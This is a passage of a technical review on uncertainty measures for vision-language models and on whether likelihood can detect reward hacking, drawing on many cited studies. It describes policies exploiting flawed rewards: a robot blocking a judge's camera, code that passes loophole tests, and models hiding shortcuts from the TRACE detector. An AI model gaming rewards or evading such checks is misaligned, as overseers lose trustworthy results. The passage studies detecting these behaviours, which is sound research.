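With the factual images, the AUROC of token entropy was 83.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and 68.4% for Qwen2.5-VL. With the counterfactual images, it was 48.4% and 44.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The questions were the same for both sets of images, so their wording can't explain the drop. A model with a strong prior that bananas are yellow answers "yellow" with low entropy whatever color the banana in the image is, so entropy can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

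Park and colleagues also report the AUROC of perplexity on ViLP as a whole and on three other datasets. VisualCoT has questions that can be answered from one region of the image, CVBench tests skills such as counting and judging distance, and MMVet mixes many kinds of question.

| Model | ViLP | VisualCoT | CVBench | MMVet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 54.6% | 56.2% | 60.3% | 79.3% |
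| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 54.2% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 55.0% | 56.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 55.3% | 62.3% | 66.4% | 67.5% |

Perplexity was almost useless on ViLP and fairly good on MMVet. The way the datasets were built probably explains much of the difference. Half of the ViLP examples pair a suggestive question with an image that contradicts it, so low perplexity is as likely to accompany an error as a correct answer. MMVet's 218 questions cover recognition, reading text in images, general knowledge, spatial relations, writing and maths, and nobody chose the images to contradict expectations. When a question is about the words on a sign, its wording gives little clue to the answer, and a model that can't read the sign will tend to spread its probability over many words.

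This explanation is an inference, because the datasets differ in other ways. MMVet's answers vary more in kind and perhaps in length, which can separate right answers from wrong ones for reasons unrelated to the image. MMVet also has only 218 questions, so its figures are not precise to the number of decimal places reported.

Perplexity may still partly reflect the conflict. In the banana example, adding the photograph lowered the probability of "yellow" from 0.90 to 0.80, and a photograph of a yellow banana would presumably have raised it. But an engineer who compares answers to many questions sees only the 0.80. A correct answer to a harder question might have a probability of 0.50, so "yellow" would look like one of the safer answers.

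Sampling several answers doesn't solve the problem either. Semantic entropy scored only between 52.0% and 64.2% on ViLP across the four models.

ViLP's images are unusual by design, whereas most bananas in ordinary photographs are yellow. Robot failures are a more common case of the same conflict between what is expected and what is shown. Given the instruction "Pull the drawer out", the expected ending is an open drawer, but the video of a failed attempt can show a closed one.

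Images can also lose information without contradicting anything. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to the part of each image that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, while average confidence stayed nearly flat. On a visual maths benchmark, covering part of the image only slightly lowered the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and turning the image into a mosaic slightly raised it. Du and colleagues averaged confidence over every token of the response, so the many reasoning tokens may have hidden a larger drop on the few that described the image.

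### Whether later training makes probabilities less useful

After its initial training, a VLM usually goes through instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests by imitating examples, and often reinforcement learning as well. These stages could affect its probabilities in different ways. Take the fire engines again, nine in ten of them red, and a model that can't see the colour. If it says "red" with probability p and "yellow" otherwise, the usual training loss is

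$$-0.9 \ln p - 0.1 \ln (1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 0.9, the true frequency. Reinforcement learning that gives 1 point for each correct answer maximises a different quantity:

$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p.$$

The expected reward is highest at p = 1, when the model always says "red", so training raises its confidence to 100% while its accuracy stays at 90%. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the reference model, which keeps the probability from reaching 1.

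A detector can still work when the model is overconfident, because a poorly calibrated score can rank answers well. The ranking suffers only if overconfidence raises the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones, or pushes all scores so close to 1 that small accidental differences decide the order.

Experiments on text-only models broadly match the calculation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the language model Mistral-7B. The version with additional DPO training on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the original and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) starts from a model that was already very overconfident. Training on correct answers cut its calibration error to about 7% on one task and 4% on another. The paper also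 tests GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO produced more accurate models but left most of their confidence values near 1.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GRPO raised the average probability an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to both its correct and incorrect responses, and narrowed the gap between the two averages. A smaller gap can make it harder to rank correct responses above incorrect ones by likelihood, although the change in AUROC also depends on how widely the values spread around each average.

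The evidence that instruction tuning harms calibration in VLMs is weak. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compares LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. This fits the calculation, since instruction tuning normally uses the same kind of loss as the initial training.

A more accurate VLM can still be worse calibrated. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about images. mPLUG-Owl3 hallucinated least, on 14.4% of questions, but had a calibration error of 48%. Its predecessor, mPLUG-Owl2, hallucinated on 22.7% and had a calibration error of 19%. The paper mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback as a known cause of poor calibration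 but doesn't test it, and the two models differ in many other respects.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Writing out a chain of reasoning before the answer, which reinforcement learning often encourages, has the largest measured effect on VLMs. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, computing perplexity from the tokens of the final answer only. The Instruct version answers directly unless prompted to reason, and the Thinking version has been trained to reason every time.

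The main metric, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much the error rate falls as an engineer discards answers, starting with the least confident. A perfect ranking scores 1, discarding answers at random scores 0, and a negative value is worse than random. The table gives the ratio for perplexity.

| Benchmark | Instruct, direct answer | Instruct, reasoning first | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
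| Breeds of cats and dogs (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 0.711 | 0.211 | 0.089 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.498 | 0.176 | 0.071 |
| Academic subjects (MMMU-Pro, vision only) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| Visual maths problems (MathVista) | 0.406 | 0.178 | −0.050 |

Perplexity ranked the direct answers reasonably well, so instruction tuning had not destroyed the signal. Asking the same model to reason first cut the ratio by more than half on every benchmark. The weights were identical in both conditions, so further training can't have caused this drop. The Thinking version did even worse on three of the four benchmarks. It differs from the Instruct version both in its training and in reasoning before it answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed.

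On MathVista, the Thinking version answered 80.3% of questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the Instruct version when it answered directly. But the Thinking version's perplexity no longer helped to identify its remaining errors.

Welch and colleagues explain this by what the reasoning already contains. By the time the model writes its final answer, it has usually stated or implied that answer, and repeating it is easy. In terms of the earlier equation, the reasoning r becomes part of the text:

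$$\log p(y \mid v, q, r) = \log p(y \mid q, r) + \log \frac{p(y \mid v, q, r)}{p(y \mid q, r)}.$$

If the reasoning r ends with "so the banana must be yellow", the first term is close to its maximum of zero, so the image can add almost nothing. The likelihood then measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, which may not be based on the image.

To test this explanation, the team took about 3,900 OK-VQA responses whose reasoning contained the final answer, masked each mention of the answer in the reasoning, and recomputed the answer's probability. The ratio for perplexity rose from 0.075 to 0.436, close to the 0.469 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.146. The explicit mentions therefore caused most of the drop in the ratio on these questions. The length of the reasoning does not explain the drop, because longer reasoning was associated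 with lower confidence.

This matters for judges that write notes before scoring, such as the one Kumar and colleagues trained to describe the images and check each claim first. A high probability on the judge's final score may show only that the score follows from the notes. TOPReward avoids this problem because it measures the probability of "True" before the model has written anything.

Agreement between separately sampled answers held up better. Welch and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and measured the share that matched the most common one. On MathVista, the ratio for this measure rose from 0.345 for the Instruct version's direct answers to 0.767 for the Thinking version, but on the pet breeds it fell from 0.525 to 0.223.

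Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make confidence less reliable if the reward accounts for it. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains VLMs to state separate confidence levels for perception and reasoning, and reports lower calibration error and higher accuracy across thirteen benchmarks. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that models trained to reason about images, OpenAI's o3 in particular, stated their confidence more accurately than instruction-tuned VLMs. Both results concern stated confidence, which can improve while token probabilities remain uninformative.

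Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to change its token probabilities. They gave it a higher reward for being confident when right, unsure when wrong, and less confident when noise covered the key part of the image. After training, covering part of the image lowered its confidence nearly five times as much as before. On the original images, though, its calibration error fell only from 64.6% to 62.2%, and the AUROC of its confidence rose from 54.8% to 59.4%, so its confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

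## Whether likelihood exposes reward-hacked outputs

Unlike an ordinary mistake, a reward-hacked output has become more common through training. Its likelihood might still expose it if the policy has to do something unusual to earn the extra reward, but that depends on which model computes the likelihood. The trained policy gives the output's current probability. The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, gives its probability before training. A VLM judge gives only the probability of its own verdict.

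### How training changes the probability of a hacked answer

The penalty for moving far from the reference model enters the training objective as follows:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the known solution to explain reward hacking in image generators:

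$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose a hacked answer is ten times less likely than an honest one under the reference model but earns 2 more reward. Z cancels when we compare the two, so with β = 0.5,

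$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{hacked})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})} = \frac{1}{10}\, e^{2/0.5} = 0.1 \times 54.6 \approx 5.5.$$

The trained policy makes the hacked answer about 5.5 times more likely than the honest one, so a check that treats low probability under this policy as a warning would flag the honest answer.

The reference model's likelihood at least points the right way, but the difference is tiny. If both answers have 200 tokens, their perplexities under the reference model differ by a factor of

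$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ln 10}{200}\Big) = e^{0.0115} \approx 1.012,$$

or about 1.2%. Ordinary differences in wording easily hide this. If the negative log-probability of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the total for a 200-token answer has a standard deviation of about 14, and the hack adds only 2.3. Reference perplexity would then have an AUROC of about 55%.

The penalty also limits how unusual a successful hack can be. With β = 0.5, an extra reward of 2 can offset a reference probability up to 54.6 times lower, so any single hacked answer that becomes more likely than the honest one has a reference perplexity at most 2% higher. Many rarer hacks could still add up, and a weaker penalty allows much stranger ones. Reference likelihood is most useful for detecting gibberish and other extreme outputs, but a strong penalty would already have prevented most of these.

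Comparing the two likelihoods doesn't help either. Rearranging the solution gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

The ratio shows which answers training made more likely, but at the optimum it adds no information beyond the reward, which the engineer already has. An answer that deserved its extra 2 points would have the same ratio as the hacked one.

### What the judge's probability refers to

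A robot's policy outputs movements, so its likelihood measures how probable the policy considers those actions. OpenVLA, for example, generates seven action tokens at each step. *CalVLA* (2026) averages the highest probability at each of the seven token positions, and notes that a high average shows that the action probabilities are concentrated but does not give a known probability of success. A robot that has learned to hold a toy above a towel, and is rewarded as if it had placed the toy on the towel, may assign very high probability to those actions.

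The judge's likelihood may not reveal that a video is unfamiliar, because the VLM computes the probability of its verdict given the video, not the probability of the video itself. Suppose a policy learns to block the camera with its gripper, and no video in the judge's training data looked like that. The judge might still give the verdict "5" a probability of 0.97. The perplexity of this one-token verdict would then be 1/0.97, or about 1.03, the same as for a familiar video of an open drawer whose verdict had the same probability.

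A judge may be less confident about an unusual video, but the way its confidence is calculated does not guarantee this. Du and colleagues, for instance, found that average confidence stayed nearly flat as noise covered the evidence in an image. Unusual inputs matter most because, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains, strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

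The judge's probability can still help with uncertain verdicts. In *VLAW* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was too optimistic in its yes-or-no verdicts on robot videos. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled episodes. But the threshold can't catch a failure if the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.95.

### Measuring uncertainty about the reward instead

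Reward hacking requires an error in the reward, so uncertainty about the reward may be a better warning than the likelihood of the output. He and colleagues apply this idea to image generators. They compare the reward used in training with two other reward models, one for aesthetic quality and one for human preferences (ImageReward). For each image x, they compute

$$U(x) = w(\tilde R(x)) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{2} w(\hat R_n(x)),$$

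where $\tilde R$ is the training reward, $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the other two, and w is the share of other images in the batch that score lower. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 20% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch.

In one experiment, the reward measured how accurately a text-recognition program could read the words requested in the prompt. The table shows results after 600 training steps. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

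| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

Without a penalty, the generator produced readable words in noisy images with blurred backgrounds. GARDO gained nearly as much text accuracy without lowering the HPSv3 score. But the method did not remove the conflict between reward and quality. Another experiment rewarded images for showing the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. GARDO matched the reward obtained without a penalty, but the HPSv3 score fell to 9.27, compared with 10.17 when every image received a penalty.

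GARDO also updates the reference model during training and gives extra reward for diverse images, so its results can't be attributed to selective penalties alone. On the text task, a version without the diversity bonus scored 9.22 on HPSv3. He et al. also report scores from the aesthetic model and ImageReward as "unseen" metrics, but GARDO uses both to choose which images to penalise, so HPSv3 is more independent evidence.

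The GARDO counting experiment shows that treating every unlikely output as suspect can hinder learning. Generators were trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model drew correctly only 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 9% with a strong penalty on every image, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO. The correct images were not reward hacks, even though they were rare under the reference model.

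Disagreement between reward models also misses some flaws, because the uncertainty stays low when all three models reward the same flaw. Similarly, VLM judges that share a language prior could agree on a success that the video doesn't show.

### Estimating the probability of an exploit

A more direct use of likelihood is to estimate how often the policy would exploit a known flaw. The research group EleutherAI tried this on text-only coding problems whose automatic tests contained deliberate loopholes, such as accepting any program that included a certain comment. A second set of tests, without these loopholes, checked whether the program worked.

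Early in training, exploits are too rare to count cheaply. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which draws examples from a model that produces exploits more often and then corrects for the difference. They trained a copy of the model on exploitative programs and had it write the opening words of its reasoning. The original model continued from each opening $y_i$. The estimate from m attempts is

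$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ended in an exploit and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the opening under the original model and the copy. If the copy writes an opening 1,000 times as often as the original would, an exploit that follows it counts for only 0.001.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
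|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates were too low by factors of several hundred to 100,000. At checkpoint 76 the estimate was above 100%, which is possible because the weights need not average 1 in a small sample. By then exploits were common enough to count directly.

The method failed early because its openings came from reasoning about cheating, but most early exploits looked accidental. Of the 56 exploits that the researchers examined at checkpoint 15, 62.5% contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass" in their reasoning. An estimate based on likelihoods covers only the forms of hacking that the engineer thinks to sample.

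The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used their slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploits would later exceed a rate of 10%, and reached an AUROC of 100%. The simplest likelihood check, the log-probability of example exploits, scored 45–50%, no better than guessing.

The prediction task was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. It had only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits. The models also learned by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reinforcement learning on coding tasks. They found that the initial hacking rate alone did not determine when hacking became detectable, and that the timing varied substantially between repeated runs. Even an accurate early estimate may therefore be of little help in predicting when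 a problem will appear.

### An alarm that also went off for a better player

If engineers have old outputs but can't safely run a new policy, they can reweight the old outputs by how much more or less likely the new policy makes them. When the two policies differ greatly, a few outputs receive nearly all the weight. The effective sample size (ESS) measures this:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

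It is 1 if all n outputs have equal weight and close to 0 if a few dominate.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tests whether a collapse in ESS signals reward hacking. The experiment used 2,000 logged games of Wordle, in which players guess a secret word, and a text-only model with 0.5 billion parameters. The flawed reward gave more points for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. The true score rewarded solving the puzzle quickly.

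| New policy | Effect on the true score | ESS | Words the old policy almost never chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harmless change | None | 0.64 | 5% |
| Better player | Higher | 0.03 | 1% |
| Worse player, no hacking | Lower | 0.12 | 12% |
| Three reward hackers | Lower | 0.00 | 15–16% |
| Failed attempt at a hacker | None | 0.00 | 12% |

The author had set the alarm to go off when ESS fell below 0.05. It went off for all three policies that hacked the reward, but also for the one that played better, and it did not go off for the one that had only become worse. ESS measures how much a policy has changed, and a policy can change greatly by improving or by hacking.

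The last column works better in this small sample, since all three hackers used more of the old policy's rarest words than any other policy did. But the failed hacker used nearly as many, although its true score hadn't changed. The author also points out that a hacker could use only plausible words and that a harmless policy could often use unusual ones, but did not build either kind of policy.

For a fairer test, the author adjusted a harmless policy until its weights varied about as much as those of one hacker. ESS and two related statistics still separated the two policies perfectly. But none of the six statistics met a criterion set in advance, which was to track the gap between the flawed reward and the true score more closely than the distance between policies. ESS came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44, below the required 0.50. Even that correlation may be misleading, because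 the estimates of the gap also relied on the hacker's unstable weights.

Another limitation is that the hackers learned by imitating a scripted player that exploited the reward. The author used this method after seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning failed. In one run, the policy began prolonging games to collect more reward, but it had stopped by the end of training. The imitation training had no penalty for choosing unusual words, so these hackers may have been easier to notice than hackers that emerge under a KL penalty.

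The alarm would be even less specific for long texts, because almost any further training would set it off. Suppose the probability ratio at each step averages 1, has a variance of 0.05 and is independent of the other steps. The expected ESS after T steps is then about $1.05^{-T}$, which is 0.75 for a six-turn game but only 0.00006 for a 200-token answer.

### Detectors that use other evidence

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) also found in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that distance from the starting model doesn't identify hacking. They trained text-only models on maths and coding problems with and without loopholes. KL divergence from the starting model changed similarly in hacking and non-hacking models, as did the length of their reasoning.

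Their detector, TRACE, relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem. It cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each and records the average reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}[\hat R \mid \text{first fraction } u \text{ of the reasoning}]\,du.$$

TRACE gives a response a score of 0.2 if the model can earn the full reward only after 80% of its reasoning, and 0.9 if a hidden hint lets it do so after 10%. TRACE flags responses that score above the starting model's average.

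In one maths test, the loophole was the correct answer disguised as a problem number. TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1. The researchers inserted these loopholes themselves. Real ones may be harder to exploit, which would leave a smaller difference in effort between exploiting the loophole and solving the task.

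TRACE is also unsuitable for tasks that a model can solve without written reasoning, which include many questions about images. When asked the color of a fire engine, a model can answer "red" immediately, whether it uses the image or guesses from the question. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that training a policy to lower its TRACE score would teach it to hide its shortcuts until the end of the reasoning.

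Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses a response X into a set of numbers S, from which it then predicts the preference Y. Training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y),$$

so that S keeps information that predicts the preference and discards the rest (β here controls the compression). The researchers compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of S over responses from the model before reinforcement learning. They then measure the distance of each new response from them:

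$$D_M = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

This Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that normally varies little. A deviation of 0.5 is five standard deviations if the feature's standard deviation is 0.1, but only half of one if it is 1.

Across four text-only language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses were clear outliers, while the trained policy's other responses stayed close to the original ones. Outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably indicate hacking. Penalising distance from the original responses during training also worked better than a KL penalty in most comparisons. When Llama 2 was trained this way, GPT-4 preferred its answers to helpfulness questions 57% of the time, preferred the KL version's answers 13% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

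Unlike the probability of a verdict, this distance measures whether the judge's input was unusual. But GPT-4 identified the hacked responses by looking for excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. A fluent, relevant description of something that isn't in the image has none of these signs, so the results don't establish that such a description would be an outlier.

### When confidence becomes the reward

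Some methods use the model's confidence as the reward itself, so they need no judge or correct answers. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes several versions that reward low entropy, a high probability for the whole response, or Self-Certainty, the measure that Cho and colleagues used to select answers. Short runs can work well on text. In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for only 10 or 20 steps and reported a gain of 21.2 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

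*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) explains that most such rewards sharpen the distribution the model already has. The KL-regularised solution gives a simple example. If the reward is the log-probability under the reference model, then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.5, training cubes each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a maths model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a single wrong answer 0.4, the right answer rises to 0.77. If the right answer starts at 0.4 instead, it falls to 0.23. In the earlier example, a model looking at a green banana gave "yellow" 0.80 and "green" 0.19, and training would raise "yellow" to 0.99. *DE-Venus* describes this danger of an overconfident policy reinforcing its own errors.

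Rewarding likelihood can also produce text that no longer answers the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained a text-only model with a bonus for responses that were likely under the reference model, if they passed at least part of an automatic check. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so perplexity fell from about 4.5 to 2.0. But the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91, and responses became very repetitive, growing from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677. A filter that rejected high perplexity would have been more likely to keep these hacked responses than the original ones.

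Perplexity is harder to exploit if the policy can't choose the text whose perplexity is measured. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes NOVER, a method that rewards reasoning for making a known correct answer more predictable. NOVER needs reference answers, which teams usually lack when they turn to a VLM judge.

The multimodal evidence comes from rewards that compare confidence with correctness. In *SAVOR*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter VLM InternVL3 to state its confidence c along with its answer. One part of the reward is $-(c-a)^2$, where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has an 80% chance of being correct, this term averages −0.20 when the model states 100% confidence and −0.16 when it states 80%, so overstating confidence lowers the term on average. The table shows results on the hardest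 version of POPE's questions about objects.

| Training | F1 score | Calibration error | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.1% | 17.5% | 64.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 89.2% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| SAVOR | 91.1% | 8.5% | 86.4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more accurate but the stated confidence less useful for finding errors, whereas SAVOR improved both. When Ding and colleagues removed the calibration reward, the calibration error rose to 26.8% while accuracy barely changed, so most of the improvement in calibration came from that reward.

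The calibration reward doesn't directly test whether the model used the image. In the fire engine example, a model that always answers "red" with 90% confidence earns −0.09 on average from this term, while a model that reads every colour correctly with full confidence earns 0. The extra reward for using the image is again small when the text predicts the answer well. *VL-Calibration* adds a reward for matching the model's stated visual confidence to a separate estimate of its visual certainty, and penalises wrong answers more heavily when that estimate is low.

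## Scores and checks that test whether the image mattered

A more direct test of whether a model used an image is to change the image and measure how much the model's predictions change. If a judge gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for a robot video and still gives 0.9 when every frame is black, the video had no effect on the verdict. An image-contrast score quantifies this change. Other methods look for signs of image use inside the model or use a second model to compare the text with the image.

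### Why the comparison needs the likelihood too

The obvious score is the image term from the banana example, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability with the image to its probability without it. On its own, this score can favour absurd answers. To illustrate this, the table adds "purple" to the invented figures for the photograph of a green banana.

| Answer | Probability without image | Probability with image | Ratio | Image term | Log-likelihood plus image term |
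|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.118 | −0.341 |
| "green" | 0.05 | 0.19 | 3.8 | +1.335 | −0.326 |
| "purple" | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | +2.303 | −4.605 |

The ratio ranks "purple" first, although the model gives it a probability of only one in a thousand even with the photograph. Rare words cause this problem because their probabilities are so small that a tiny increase can produce a large ratio.

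Adding the log-likelihood restores the information that the ratio discards:

$$s(y) = \log p(y\mid v,q) + \alpha \log \frac{p(y\mid v,q)}{p(y\mid q)}.$$

With α = 1, "green" scores slightly higher than "yellow" and far higher than "purple". "Green" ranks first for any α between about 0.99 and 5.4. Below that range, the language prior dominates and "yellow" ranks first, while above it "purple" does. The likelihood term therefore protects against absurd answers only if the image term doesn't outweigh it, and the right balance can change between questions.

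### Masking what the model attended to

Park and colleagues' method, VAUQ, combines the same two ingredients but measures both with entropy and removes only part of the image. Attention weights determine how strongly each earlier token influences the model's computation of the next one, so they roughly indicate which parts of the image the model used.

1. The model answers the question with the image, and a program records the average token entropy of the answer.
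2. The program adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to each visual token, over the middle and later layers, and selects the most attended K% of the visual tokens.
3. The model processes the same answer again with those visual tokens blocked, and the program records the entropy again.

The score subtracts the rise in entropy from the original entropy:

$$s_{\text{VAUQ}} = H(y\mid v,q) - \alpha\,\big[H(y\mid v_{\text{masked}},q) - H(y\mid v,q)\big].$$

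A high score marks an answer as suspect. An answer looks safe if the model's confidence was high with the full image and much lower once the important parts were removed.

The banana and the blue car show the effect. Suppose masking removes the whole photograph, α is 1, and all colours other than yellow and green count as one answer for the banana. The model's entropy about the banana is 0.54 with the photograph and 0.39 without it, so the photograph made the model less certain, and the score is 0.69. For the car, suppose eight other colours share the remaining probability equally. The entropy is 0.92 with the photograph and 2.16 without it, which gives a score of −0.33. The car would be the riskier answer by entropy alone, but the banana is correctly ranked as riskier by its VAUQ score.

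On ViLP, whose counterfactual images contradict the expected answer, VAUQ reached an AUROC of 77.0% with the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and 64–70% with the other three models. Perplexity scored about 55% with all four. On the more ordinary questions in MMVet, where perplexity already worked fairly well, VAUQ beat it by 2 to 8 points. The next table shows VAUQ's two components separately on ViLP.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5, factual images | LLaVA-1.5, counterfactual images | Qwen2.5-VL, factual images | Qwen2.5-VL, counterfactual images |
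|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 83.2% | 48.4% | 68.4% | 44.5% |
| Rise in entropy after masking | 60.9% | 75.2% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| VAUQ | 83.6% | 70.4% | 68.1% | 60.1% |

The rise in entropy detects errors on counterfactual images, where entropy fails, but does poorly on factual images, where entropy works. Combining the two scores lowers accuracy on the counterfactual images by a few points compared with using the rise alone, but keeps nearly all of entropy's accuracy on the factual ones. Using only the rise in entropy would lose most of the ability to find errors on images that agree with expectations, which are the more common kind.

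Masking the attended region also worked slightly better than removing the whole image. On VisualCoT, where people marked the region containing the evidence, masking the attended region with LLaVA-1.5 gave an AUROC of 77.8%, compared with 78.6% for masking the marked region, 75.2% for blanking the image and 73.3% for random masking. Blanking the image therefore gives most of the benefit.

VAUQ took 0.73 seconds per ViLP question with LLaVA-1.5, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy, because it doesn't generate extra answers. It requires no training, but Park and colleagues chose α and K on held-out examples for each model and dataset. Their choices ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 for α and from 20 to 80 for K. Settings chosen on one dataset can still work on another. Those from MMVet gave 72.3% on CVBench, compared with 73.2% for settings chosen on CVBench itself.

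VAUQ is less suitable for choosing between answers to the same question. Entropy describes the whole distribution over possible words, so if the entire photograph is removed, "yellow" and "green" get the same score. VAUQ can flag a risky question without indicating which answer is better. When Cho and colleagues used it to select among sampled responses, with α fixed at 1, it averaged 62.1%, 68.2% and 71.5% on three models. Self-Certainty, which doesn't test the image, averaged 62.4%, 67.8% and 70.8%.

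### Adding attention to the likelihood

Cho and colleagues designed their own method, LookBack, for this selection task. It doesn't change the image. Instead, it measures the share of the model's attention that goes to the visual tokens as it predicts each word. With L layers and H attention heads (units that each compute a separate set of weights) per layer, this share is

$$A_t = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{visual tokens}} a_{t,k}^{(\ell,h)},$$

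where $a_{t,k}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention to token k when the model predicts token t. LookBack adds the logarithm of this share to the token's log-probability, and then takes a weighted average in which words with more attention to the image count for more:

$$S = \frac{\sum_t A_t^{\lambda}\,\big(\log p_t + \alpha\log A_t\big)}{\sum_t A_t^{\lambda}}.$$

For Qwen2.5-VL, Cho and colleagues set α to 0.5 and λ to 1.25. Suppose the model writes two words with a probability of 0.8 each, but devotes 30% of its attention to the image for the first and 5% for the second. Their scores are −0.83 and −1.72, and the first word gets 9.4 times the weight of the second. The weighting is meant to keep easily predicted filler words from hiding a false object, as they do in an ordinary average.

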